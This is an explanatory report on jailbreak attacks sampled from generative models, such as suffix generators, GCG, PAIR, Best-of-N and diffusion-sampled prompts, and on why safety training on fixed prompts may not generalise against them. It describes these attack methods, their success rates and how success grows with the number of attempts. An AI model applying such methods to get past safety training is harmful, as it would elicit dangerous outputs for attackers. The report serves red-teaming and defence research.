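# Attacks sampled from generative models, and whether safety training on fixed prompts withstands them

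## What are sampled attacks and fixed-prompt defences?

In a sampled attack, the attacker draws prompts from a generative model and submits them to a language model. The attack succeeds if any of them elicits a harmful answer. In a fixed-prompt defence, the defender trains the language model to resist attacks using a set of prompts chosen before training, or altered versions of them. The generative model can keep producing prompts outside that set, so the value of the defence depends on how well the training generalises to them.

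Language models learn from internet text, some of which is offensive or dangerous. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning, further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite this training is called a jailbreak. Developers also look for such prompts to fix the weakness, a practice called red-teaming. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) treats jailbreaking and red-teaming as closely related activities that differ mainly in purpose.

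Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and trains it never to name the murderer. A reader asks who killed the colonel, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks whom the inspector arrested in the last chapter, or asks the original question in Portuguese. The answer is the same each time, but if the training set held only the first wording, the chatbot may not refuse the others. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) gives translation and a switch to the past tense as examples of simple changes that still get past real models trained to resist attacks.

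### How researchers count a success

The target model is the model under attack. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, reads each answer and decides whether it is harmful. Most studies take their requests from a public benchmark such as HarmBench, a collection of harmful behaviours with separate portions for training and testing. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt yields a harmful answer. The sample budget (N) is the number of attempts allowed per behaviour, and the per-sample success probability (α) is the chance that a single draw from the generator succeeds. Some studies instead report the share of single prompts that succeed, which can be far lower than the ASR for the same attack because one success in N attempts is enough for a behaviour to count towards the ASR.

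An ASR also depends on the judge. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked some of their automated judge's decisions by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks may have been false alarms. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies that also tests 20 attacks on 11 models, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a judge score the same answers again with a different description of the behaviour and got different success rates. They also found that a low ASR can mean the target model failed to carry out a garbled request, which is little evidence that it is safe. Comparisons within one study, with one judge and one set of requests, are therefore more reliable than comparisons across studies.

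Sampled attacks happen at inference time, while the finished model is answering. The attacker changes the input but not the target model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Someone with a copy of the weights could also change them, for instance by fine-tuning the refusals away, but Hong and colleagues class that separately as model modification. An attacker who only reads the weights to compute a better prompt is still attacking at inference time. Researchers call access to the weights white-box access, and they call an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs black-box.

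### Where an attack generator comes from

One way to obtain a generator is to reward a language model for writing prompts that make the target model fail. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, using a method that much later work follows. One model writes test questions, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the offensive replies. Their target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They first asked a pretrained model for half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to draw replies that the classifier scored as offensive, which raised the rate to over 40%.

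Lee and colleagues write the usual objective for such an attacker in a form that, with simpler symbols, comes to

maximise E[s(x, y)] − λ · KL(g ‖ g₀).

Here x is a prompt drawn from the generator g, y is the target model's answer, and s is the judge's score for harm. The second term penalises g for moving away from g₀, the ordinary language model it started as. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far g has moved, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Without a penalty, the generator tends towards mode collapse, the repetition of a few successful kinds of output. A weak penalty may not prevent this. In the most successful setting that Perez and colleagues tried, 78% of the questions contained the same word.

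A generator can also be trained on attacks that have already worked. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, started with 1,686 suffixes, short strings of text that an earlier search method had optimised to break down refusals when added to the end of a request. They trained a variational autoencoder on them, a network that compresses each suffix into a list of numbers and learns to rebuild it. Feeding random numbers into the rebuilding half then produces new suffixes. The generator doesn't take the request as input, so the same suffixes can be used with any request. Producing one took 0.04 seconds, against 3.46 seconds for the strongest rival generator. The original suffixes came from attacks on three small open models, none of which was a target, so every reported success is a case of transfer, meaning that the attack worked on a model that wasn't used to make it. The ASR was 99% on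 GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, both now old models.

Rajput and Subramanyam argue briefly that fitting a generator to the distribution of collected suffixes should preserve their success. Let J(s) be the probability that suffix s works on a randomly chosen request. The average of J under the generator can differ from its average over the collected suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of suffixes. This inequality is correct but gives little assurance about new suffixes, so the evidence that those work is the measured ASR. The collection's distribution assigns zero probability to any string outside it, so the distance is close to 1 for a generator that mostly writes new strings, and the bound then permits almost any success rate.

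The remaining source is a model of whole conversations. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it gives the probability of an answer given a prompt. An attacker has the reverse problem of finding a prompt that will produce a chosen harmful answer. A diffusion language model learns to restore words masked anywhere in a passage, and it can fill them in in any order. The attacker can therefore supply the answer and leave the prompt for the model to fill in, as ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduced this method, which needs no special training of the generator and no access to the target model while it generates prompts. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) catalogued fifty papers on diffusion in adversarial work and found only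 four that use it to attack text models.

Some methods combine these sources. Lee and colleagues first train an attacker by reward, save the prompts that score well, and then fit a fresh copy of the original model to the saved prompts. The resulting distribution is what matters to a defender, because it determines which prompts are likely to arrive and how much they vary.

### Attacks that search or make random changes

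Many of the attacks used to test defences do not come from a learned generator. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG leaves the request intact and adds a suffix. At each step, it shortlists replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) using the target model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output. It then tries a batch of these replacements and keeps the one that most raises the probability that the model will begin its response by complying. The search can run over several requests and models at once, and the resulting suffixes sometimes transfer to other models. The paper reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% on Claude.

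A search of this kind produces one string, and an attacker who wants a different one has to run it again. A generator needs most of its computation up front, for training or fitting, and very little for each further prompt. The two approaches are still connected, because the suffixes that Rajput and Subramanyam collected came from GCG. Their generator is in effect a model of the strings that many separate searches produced.

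Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), uses a language model to write its prompts, but each attempt depends on the ones before it. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score, then tries again. Draws from a finished generator are independent, so an attacker can make thousands of them in parallel before contacting the target model.

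Best-of-N is the simplest of the three. It randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds character noise until one version succeeds. It also samples its attacks, but from a distribution that isn't learned and stays close to the original wording. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) reports a replication on Llama 3 8B that tried 5,000 altered versions of each of 159 requests. The success rate per prompt was 3.4% (26,946 of 795,000), an average of about 170 successes per request. A request counts towards the ASR if at least one of its versions succeeds.

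Best-of-N also shows why sampling many prompts should be distinguished from sampling many answers to one prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested this by resubmitting successful prompts 100 times each. At an ordinary level of randomness, the text prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time, with rates from roughly 15% to 46% depending on the target model. The original successes were therefore partly due to luck in which answer was sampled. Hu and colleagues measure the effect of this luck alone with what they call a direct attack, which samples many answers to the original, unchanged request. In this report, a sampled attack is one that varies the prompt, and a careful experiment needs some control for the randomness of the answers.

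### What a fixed-prompt defence holds fixed

The word "fixed" can refer to the list of requests (which harms the training covers), their wording (when each request appears in only one form or a few), or the attack method (the kind of alteration the model learns to withstand). A defence may vary one of these and hold the others constant. R2D2, for example, is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. It keeps running GCG during training, so the attack suffixes change as the model changes, but the requests come from a set list and GCG is the only attack used. A robustness-trained model is one that has had this sort of training in addition to ordinary safety fine-tuning.

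Refusal tuning trains a model on fixed requests, without simulating any attack. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues use, the data consist of harmful requests, each paired with one harmful and one harmless answer. The training objective has a "toward" term that makes the harmless answer more probable and an "away" term that makes the harmful one less probable.

R2D2's repeated searches take a lot of computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a substitute that needs less, continuous adversarial training (CAT). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues developed CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) and reported that it needs 299 times less computation than R2D2. CAT alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in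 the model. For a request x, it finds the shift δ, within a set size, that makes the harmful answer most probable, and then trains the model to refuse at x + δ. The shift is new at every step, but the requests, their wording, the rule for altering them and the safe answer, a single sentence of refusal, stay the same.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues shift the hidden activations, the intermediate results of the model's computation, at four layers and train the model to refuse despite the shift. Another language model wrote the requests beforehand, and the researchers kept one from each cluster of similar requests. This makes the list more varied, but each request still has only one wording.

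The method in *MixAT* (2025), also called MixAT, varies the wording of harmful requests by paraphrasing them with a set of persuasion techniques. It applies CAT's shifts to the paraphrases in some training batches and to the original requests in the others. It includes paraphrases because most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any actual text, so CAT alone can miss attacks that rephrase a request. The list of requests, the paraphrasing method and the type of shift all stay fixed. A variant that adds GCG suffixes was slightly more robust but took eight times as much compute.

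Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, are the hardest defence to classify. The method retrains the model so that the internal representations that accompany harmful answers point in a direction unrelated to their original one, which disrupts the answer as it forms. It uses no simulated attacks, and its inventors call it attack-agnostic, arguing that these representations do not depend on which prompt led to them. For Llama 3, which already refused most plain requests, they removed the requests from some of the training examples and kept only the answers. Such a defence depends less on the wording of prompts, at least in principle, but the harmful answers still come from a set that an uncensored model wrote in advance. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each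 model resisted attacks well within its own category, and its resistance elsewhere depended largely on how close the other category was to the training data. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less than training on a broad one such as illegal activities.

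## Why might a defence that passes on its own prompts fail on new ones?

A test on the training prompts measures how a model behaves on those prompts, but an attacker can send others. Hu and colleagues describe the difference with two quantities from earlier work on adversarial training: the empirical robust risk, which a defender can estimate, and the population robust risk, which the defender wants to reduce.

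Both are averages of a robust loss. Take a prompt x and a harmful answer y, and let L be a penalty that grows as the model, with weights θ, becomes more likely to give that answer. The robust loss is the largest penalty that any permitted change δ to the prompt can cause:

ℓ(x, y; θ) = max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ).

Δ is the set of permitted changes. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), for example, δ is a shift in the prompt's embeddings. The population robust risk is the average of ℓ over the distribution q of prompts and answers in real language, and the empirical robust risk is its average over the n pairs in the training set:

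R_pop(θ) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ)], with (x, y) drawn from q

R_emp(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

Hu and colleagues' main definition of q covers all language, but their proof uses a narrower version that covers only pairs with a harmful answer. The narrower version suits the problem better. It draws a harmful answer according to how common it is, then draws a prompt that could have led to it. Past-tense requests therefore count in proportion to how often people write them. An attacker doesn't have to follow these proportions, so a particular attack can have a high success rate even when the population risk is low.

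### Two sources of error

A defender can't usually compute the robust loss exactly, because finding the worst change to a prompt is a hard search problem. Training uses the worst change that a limited search happens to find. If R_found is the average loss at those changes, then

R_pop − R_found = (R_pop − R_emp) + (R_emp − R_found).

The last bracket is the adversarial optimisation error, which comes from a weak search near each training prompt. For the chatbot that must not name the murderer, this error would include a scrambled version of "who killed the colonel?" that the search missed. The second-to-last bracket is the data distribution approximation error, which comes from a training set that leaves out much of the language. It would include the Portuguese version of the question if the training set had nothing like it.

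A better search reduces only the optimisation error. A perfect search would make R_found equal to R_emp, but it would not change the distance from R_emp to R_pop, because that depends on which prompts are in the training set.

The two errors are less separate if Δ is very large. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but put practically no limit on the size of the embedding shifts. A shift of unlimited size can turn a prompt into any other prompt with the same number of tokens, so an exact maximum over all shifts would cover many rewordings. But the actual search starts at the original prompt and follows the gradient in the direction that raises the penalty fastest, so it may never come near a natural rewording.

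Their results on Llama 3 8B fit this explanation. After CAT, the ASR was 4% for GCG but 88% for prompts sampled from a diffusion language model. When they instead trained on diffusion-sampled prompts without embedding shifts, the ASR for such prompts fell to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

Reducing the optimisation error is still worthwhile, and it is not obvious why training against embedding shifts should help against attacks made of real tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* gives a mathematical explanation for a linear transformer, a much simpler relative of a language model. The model receives a series of worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to the next one. The attack alters the last few examples. The paper proves an upper bound on the model's error under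 attack, and the bound falls as the embedding shifts used in training get larger. The model embeds an input by multiplying it by a matrix, so a small change to the input causes only a limited shift in the embedding. Training against large enough shifts therefore prepares the model for changes to the input too.

The bound also depends on how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, and it is smallest when the stretching is neither too strong nor too weak. The researchers added a penalty for uneven stretching to CAT and tested the result on six language models with six attacks. It gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than CAT alone. This supports the theory, although the proof covers only linear transformers on regression tasks drawn from a single distribution. The proof therefore helps explain protection against changes near familiar inputs but does not address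 unfamiliar ones.

### A bound based on coverage

How much worse can a model do when its prompts come from a new distribution? Let t(x) be the probability of prompt x under the training distribution, g(x) its probability under the attack generator, and F(x) the chance that the trained model gives a harmful answer to it. The failure rates are then

R_train = Σ t(x)F(x) and R_attack = Σ g(x)F(x).

Suppose that g(x) is at most W times t(x) for every prompt that the training distribution can produce. Let u be the share of attacks that fall on prompts it can never produce. For the covered prompts, replacing g(x) with W·t(x) can only increase the sum, which gives at most W·R_train. For the uncovered prompts, F(x) is at most 1, so they contribute at most u. Adding the two parts gives

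R_attack ≤ W·R_train + u.

With a training failure rate of 1%, W = 30 and no uncovered attacks, the attack failure rate is at most 30%. It reaches this limit if the model always fails on 1% of the training distribution and the generator produces those prompts 30 times as often. If 40% of attacks are uncovered, the limit rises to 70%, and reducing the training failure rate to zero would only lower the limit to 40%.

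Even with full coverage, the bound is useful only if the training failure rate is very low. To guarantee an attack failure rate of at most 5% when W = 30, the defender needs a training failure rate below about 0.17%. At W = 100, a 1% training failure rate gives no guarantee. These rates are for single prompts, so an attacker who can make many attempts per request will succeed more often.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result for classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, such as a spam filter moved from one user's mailbox to another's. Their bound has an extra term for disagreement among classifiers that vote, which is zero when there is only one classifier. Like the bound above, theirs allows for the worst case on inputs that the training distribution cannot produce. Germain and colleagues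 considered it hardly possible to estimate the error on those inputs without further assumptions.

They also give versions that replace the largest ratio with a kind of average. One multiplies the root-mean-square ratio by the square root of the training failure rate. If that ratio is 2, a 1% failure rate gives a limit of 20%, plus any uncovered attacks. This version is useful when the generator strongly favours a few prompts, since those few would make W very large.

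To apply any of these bounds to a language model, we have to decide which prompts count as covered by training. If only the exact training strings count, u is close to 1 for almost any generator and the bound is useless, as with the collected suffixes in Rajput and Subramanyam's argument. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) discusses a "weight ratio" that compares two distributions over regions of the input space as well as at single points. A region could be a kind of prompt, such as questions in Portuguese or requests in the past tense. W then compares how common each kind is among the attacks and in training, and u is the share of attacks whose kind does not appear in training.

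When prompts are grouped this way, the bound also requires that the model fail no more often on the attacker's examples of a kind than on the training examples of that kind. An attacker who picks the most effective wordings within a well-covered kind violates this assumption without changing W.

The bound also leaves out what the model infers beyond its examples. It counts each uncovered attack as a success, as if the model had only memorised a list of refusals. A chatbot that has learned what a spoiler is may refuse the Portuguese question without having seen a refusal in Portuguese. A bound of 70% is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 2%, and only experiments can show the actual rate. CAT's limited success against attacks made of real text is a sign that models infer something beyond their examples.

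### How much data robust learning needs

R_train in the bound is the failure rate on fresh draws from the training distribution. The failure rate on the prompts the model trained on can be much lower. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a large difference of this kind in image classifiers. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their network classified nearly all the training images correctly even when an adversary altered them, but its accuracy on altered test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so ordinary overfitting explains little of the failure.

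Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case to see whether better algorithms could remove the difference. Each data point has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the centres of the two distributions are opposite each other. Each coordinate carries a signal of size about 1 and noise of the order of d^¼, so with 10,000 coordinates the noise is roughly ten times the signal. A single coordinate is then nearly useless for telling the classes apart, but all of them together separate the classes well. One training example is enough to produce a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%.

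Now let an adversary move every coordinate by up to r. The number of examples needed for a robust classifier is then about

n ≈ r²√d,

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. If r stays the same and the number of coordinates grows a hundredfold, the number of examples must grow about tenfold, while ordinary learning still needs only one. With too few examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error of nearly one half, however much computing power it uses.

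The proof works because a few noisy examples give only a rough estimate of where the centres are. The adversary can exploit that uncertainty by shifting both clouds until they can't be told apart using those examples alone. One fixed shift per class is enough, and the adversary can choose it without seeing the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the result therefore also applies when the whole test distribution moves and nobody alters individual inputs. This is closer to a sampled attack, where the generator supplies a different distribution of prompts.

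The result depends on the shape of the data and on the learner having no prior knowledge of the centres. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust on such data, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to −1 or +1 needs only one, because the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A similar rounding step made robust learning much easier on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

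Hu and colleagues give two reasons why small training sets leave language models exposed, citing this work for one and the variety of language for the other. The theorem supports the general point, but it can't be used to calculate how many prompts are needed, because language is not Gaussian and a pretrained model starts with a great deal of prior knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues name such knowledge as one way around their lower bound. Rounding, however, is unlikely to help against rewording, because a reworded request is already ordinary text and has no nearby "clean" version to restore.

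### Sampling the missing prompts from a model

If the training set is too small, the defender could draw more prompts from a generative model of language, and Hu and colleagues built their own training method on this idea. Their theoretical argument for it is a surrogate fidelity theorem. The surrogate is a diffusion language model that produces a prompt x for a given harmful answer y. Let p(x | y) be the distribution of its prompts and q(x | y) the corresponding distribution in real language. Let R_diff be the average robust loss when the surrogate supplies the prompts. The theorem assumes that the robust loss always lies between −M and M, and that the total variation distance between p(x | y) and q(x | y), averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε. Then

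|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

The proof applies the total variation inequality from Rajput and Subramanyam's argument to each harmful answer, then averages over the answers. The inequality has a factor of 2M because the loss can range from −M to M.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so M = 1. If the model's risk on the surrogate's prompts is 1% and ε is 0.1, the theorem limits the population risk to 21%. For any non-negative loss, the two risks can't differ by more than M, so the bound gives no information once ε reaches one half. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* uses a sharper form of the same inequality, which multiplies the distance by the full range of the function. For a non-negative loss, this form limits the difference to Mε. The limit in the example falls to 11%, and the bound remains informative until ε reaches 1.

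Nobody has measured ε for real language, because doing so would require the true probability of every prompt that could have led to a given harmful answer. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* offers indirect evidence. Diffusion models with more pretraining data made more successful attacks, which the paper takes as a sign of higher fidelity. But attack success is a poor substitute for ε, because a generator that repeated one very effective kind of prompt would have a high success rate even though its prompts were distributed very differently from real language.

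There is also reason to expect ε to be large, because small errors can add up over a long sequence. For example, the total variation distance between one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. For sequences of 100 tosses, it is almost 0.7. Similarly, a model that is slightly wrong about each word may be very wrong about whole prompts.

The theorem also describes a simpler procedure than the one Hu and colleagues used. It compares real language with everything the surrogate produces, for harmful answers drawn at their natural frequency. Hu and colleagues took the harmful answers from a dataset and, for each answer, kept only the few generated prompts that worked best against the target model. This selection may make training more effective, but it moves the training prompts away from the distribution in the theorem. The number of prompts is also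 finite, so the training prompts still differ from further draws.

Even a very small ε would limit only the average risk. A kind of prompt that always defeats the defence but makes up one in a thousand prompts in real language would add only 0.1 percentage points to the population failure rate. An attacker who discovers it can send only prompts of that kind, and one who keeps sampling will probably come across it within a few thousand draws.

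### Why rare behaviour can still be prompted

Safety training often makes a harmful behaviour very unlikely without removing it altogether. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can then bring the behaviour back. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

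P = a·P_bad + (1 − a)·P_good.

The number a is the weight of the bad part before the model has read any prompt. It can be tiny but must be above zero.

As the model reads a prompt, the weights of the good and bad parts change according to Bayes' rule. Text that is more likely under P_bad than under P_good raises the weight of the bad part. The theorem assumes that P_bad stays distinguishable from P_good, in the sense that each further sentence drawn from P_bad raises the log of the odds in its favour by more than some fixed β on average. If the bad part's starting weight a is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and three sentences bring them to about 3 to 1 in favour of the bad part.

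Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They also assume that the average score of the bad part stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Their theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + η, for any chosen margin η, with a length of

(1/β)(log(1/a) + log(1/η) + log 4) sentences.

The length depends on the logarithm of 1/a, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences.

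The main theorem shows that such a prompt exists but not how to find one. An extension shows that P_bad can itself serve as an attack generator if the log-odds don't vary too much from one draw to another, because most sufficiently long prompts sampled from it will then work. For one behaviour, the researchers estimated β at 20 and the variance at 50 per sentence. With those values, their formula gives a success probability of at least 90% for prompts of just over five sentences, provided that a and the chosen margin are not extremely small.

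An attacker can't extract P_bad from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute in their experiments, a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. They fed text from this copy to the ordinary chat version. As the prompts grew longer, the chat model's behaviour moved towards the copy's, and the change came after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A single sentence can express the behaviours they tested, which were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Detailed instructions for causing harm take more than one sentence, and the theorem in its basic form covers only the next sentence the model produces.

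The most doubtful assumptions are that the bad part stays bad after every prompt and that it always stays easy to tell from the good part. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but a mixture with these properties may not exist for a given model and behaviour. Training could in principle produce a model that never continues in the bad style, however much of it the prompt contains. The theorem also gives no success rate for generators other than P_bad, since effective prompts could exist but be very rare among those a particular attacker samples.

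Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained model it came from. Safety training may therefore have made the bad behaviour rarer, which lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, while also making it easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which shortens that prompt. They conjecture, but have not proved, that safety training of this kind can make some unwanted behaviours easier to reach by prompting.

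## How much does the number of attempts matter?

A defence can make each prompt much less likely to succeed and still fail against an attacker who sends many of them. Suppose the detective-novel chatbot names the murderer in response to one in every thousand questions that a generator writes. The per-sample success probability α is then 0.001, and a single draw fails with probability 1 − α. If the draws are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − α)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

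1 − (1 − α)^N.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability α = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 100 attempts and 86% for 2,000, the number used in the main experiments with diffusion-sampled prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula for repeated attempts at both maths problems and jailbreaks, and *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* applies it to prompts sampled from an attack generator.

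When α is small, the ASR depends almost entirely on αN, the expected number of successes, so an attacker facing a tenth of the α needs about ten times as many prompts for the same chance of success. If safety training lowers α from 10% to 0.1%, the ASR falls by a factor of 100 for an attacker with one attempt, but only from nearly 100% to 86% for an attacker with 2,000. To keep the ASR below 5% against 2,000 attempts, the defender would have to bring α below about 1 in 39,000.

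### SALSA at different budgets

Rajput and Subramanyam trained SALSA, a suffix generator, on 1,686 collected suffixes. It is a useful test of the formula because they measured its ASR at seven different numbers of attempts. In their main experiments, they drew 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. The ASR was 96% on Llama-2-13b-chat and 100% on both Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. The closest rival was AmpleGCG-Plus, a language model that writes suffixes for a given request. With the same number of attempts, it scored 99% on Llama-2-13b-chat and 100% on the other two models.

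The two methods differed more on GPT-4o, where SALSA's ASR was 45%, against 1% for the standard version of AmpleGCG-Plus and 22% for a version trained on suffixes from more models. Part of SALSA's advantage came from its collection of suffixes. When Rajput and Subramanyam skipped the generator and drew 100 suffixes per request straight from the collection, the ASR on GPT-4o was 32%. The generator seems to improve on the attacks it learned from, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (36–55% with the generator and 24–42% without it).

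Like GPT-4o, the three open models are now old. SALSA also had an attack success rate of 100% on three newer open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but Rajput and Subramanyam did not test it on any model trained for robustness.

For the budget test, they attacked Llama-2-13b-chat with 1 to 100 suffixes per request. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions for α = 0.05, the success rate they measured with one attempt.

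| Attempts per request (N) | Measured ASR | Formula with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The formula gives roughly the right shape but is too high at the larger budgets. Some of the difference may be chance. The estimate of α comes from 5 successes in 100 requests, so the true value could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Five further runs at N = 100 also averaged a higher ASR, 98.6%.

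Rajput and Subramanyam take the steep rise as evidence that the generator produces many different suffixes, each fairly weak. A generator that produced only a few reliable suffixes would do well from the first attempt. But a single weak suffix, sent repeatedly, could produce a similar curve because the target model's answers vary between attempts, so the budget test alone doesn't show that the suffixes vary.

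### Why some requests hold out longer

The formula applies to one request with a fixed α, but an ASR averages over many requests, some harder to break than others. Suppose α is 9.9% for half the requests and 0.1% for the other half, so the average is still 5%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken almost all of the easy requests but only about 10% of the hard ones, giving an ASR of 55%. If α were 5% for every request, the ASR would be 99%. The extra attempts are mostly wasted on easy requests, which a few attempts would have broken.

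Schaeffer and colleagues studied this effect using Best-of-N results for 159 requests from HarmBench. The chance that every attempt at a given request fails shrinks exponentially as N grows, but the share of all requests that remain unbroken usually shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b. They prove that this happens when enough requests have α close to zero, and that b depends on how densely the requests cluster there. Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack broke every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in ASR, which climbed faster than the power law predicts.

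Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same idea to forecast the ASR at large budgets from a small test. They assume that α varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. If U(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts, then for a larger budget N

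U(N) ≈ U(n) · (n/N)^a.

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a = 0.4, about 16% should still be unbroken after 1,000. A Beta distribution also fits SALSA's budget test better than a single α does. With a mean of 5% and a = 3, it predicts an ASR of 50% at 15 attempts, 85% at 50 and 95% at 100. The measured values were 48%, 84% and 96%.

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, estimating α separately for each request and putting it into the repeated-draw formula, had an average error of 12 points. The error is large because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, which implies that no attempt on it will ever succeed.

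The Beta model assumes the opposite, that every request breaks eventually, so it can't identify requests that never break. The fitted values also apply only to the requests, attack, target and judge in the test.

The same experiments show that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. With one attempt each against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained suffix generator called ADV-LLM had a higher ASR than random scrambling of the text. Scrambling overtook it by the fifteenth attempt and reached an ASR of 93% at 1,000 attempts, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

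### Sampling more answers to the same prompt

An attacker can also use extra attempts to sample more answers to the same prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined attacks such as GCG, whose evaluations usually devote almost all their computation to improving a prompt and then score a single answer. They left the attacks unchanged but sampled many answers to the resulting prompts, using 100 HarmBench requests and four open models. For GCG, going from 1 answer to 50 raised the ASR from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3% to 12% on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers.

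These gains partly reflect the larger number of attempts, so Beyer and colleagues also compared attacks using the same total computation. Shifting some of it from improving prompts to sampling answers raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points. One step of prompt improvement took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more answer, depending on the attack. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts with further steps, mainly by reducing refusals. In most cases, the answers that complied were no more harmful than before.

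The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model an attack succeeds on more often. With one answer, GCG was less successful on Gemma 3 1B than on Llama 3.1 8B (25% against 32%), but with 50 it was more successful on Gemma (73% against 65%).

Sampling many answers can produce a harmful one even without an attack prompt. When Beyer and colleagues sent the original harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 12% for one answer to between 61% and 71% for 1,000, depending on how randomly the model chose its words. For the circuit-breaker model, it rose from 1% to between 9% and 13%. A suitable control for an experiment that draws 1,000 different prompts would therefore be 1,000 answers to the unchanged request.

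### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes accumulate over many attempts just as real successes do. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, there is an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 attempts. A study would then report an ASR of about 86% for a model whose true ASR is zero.

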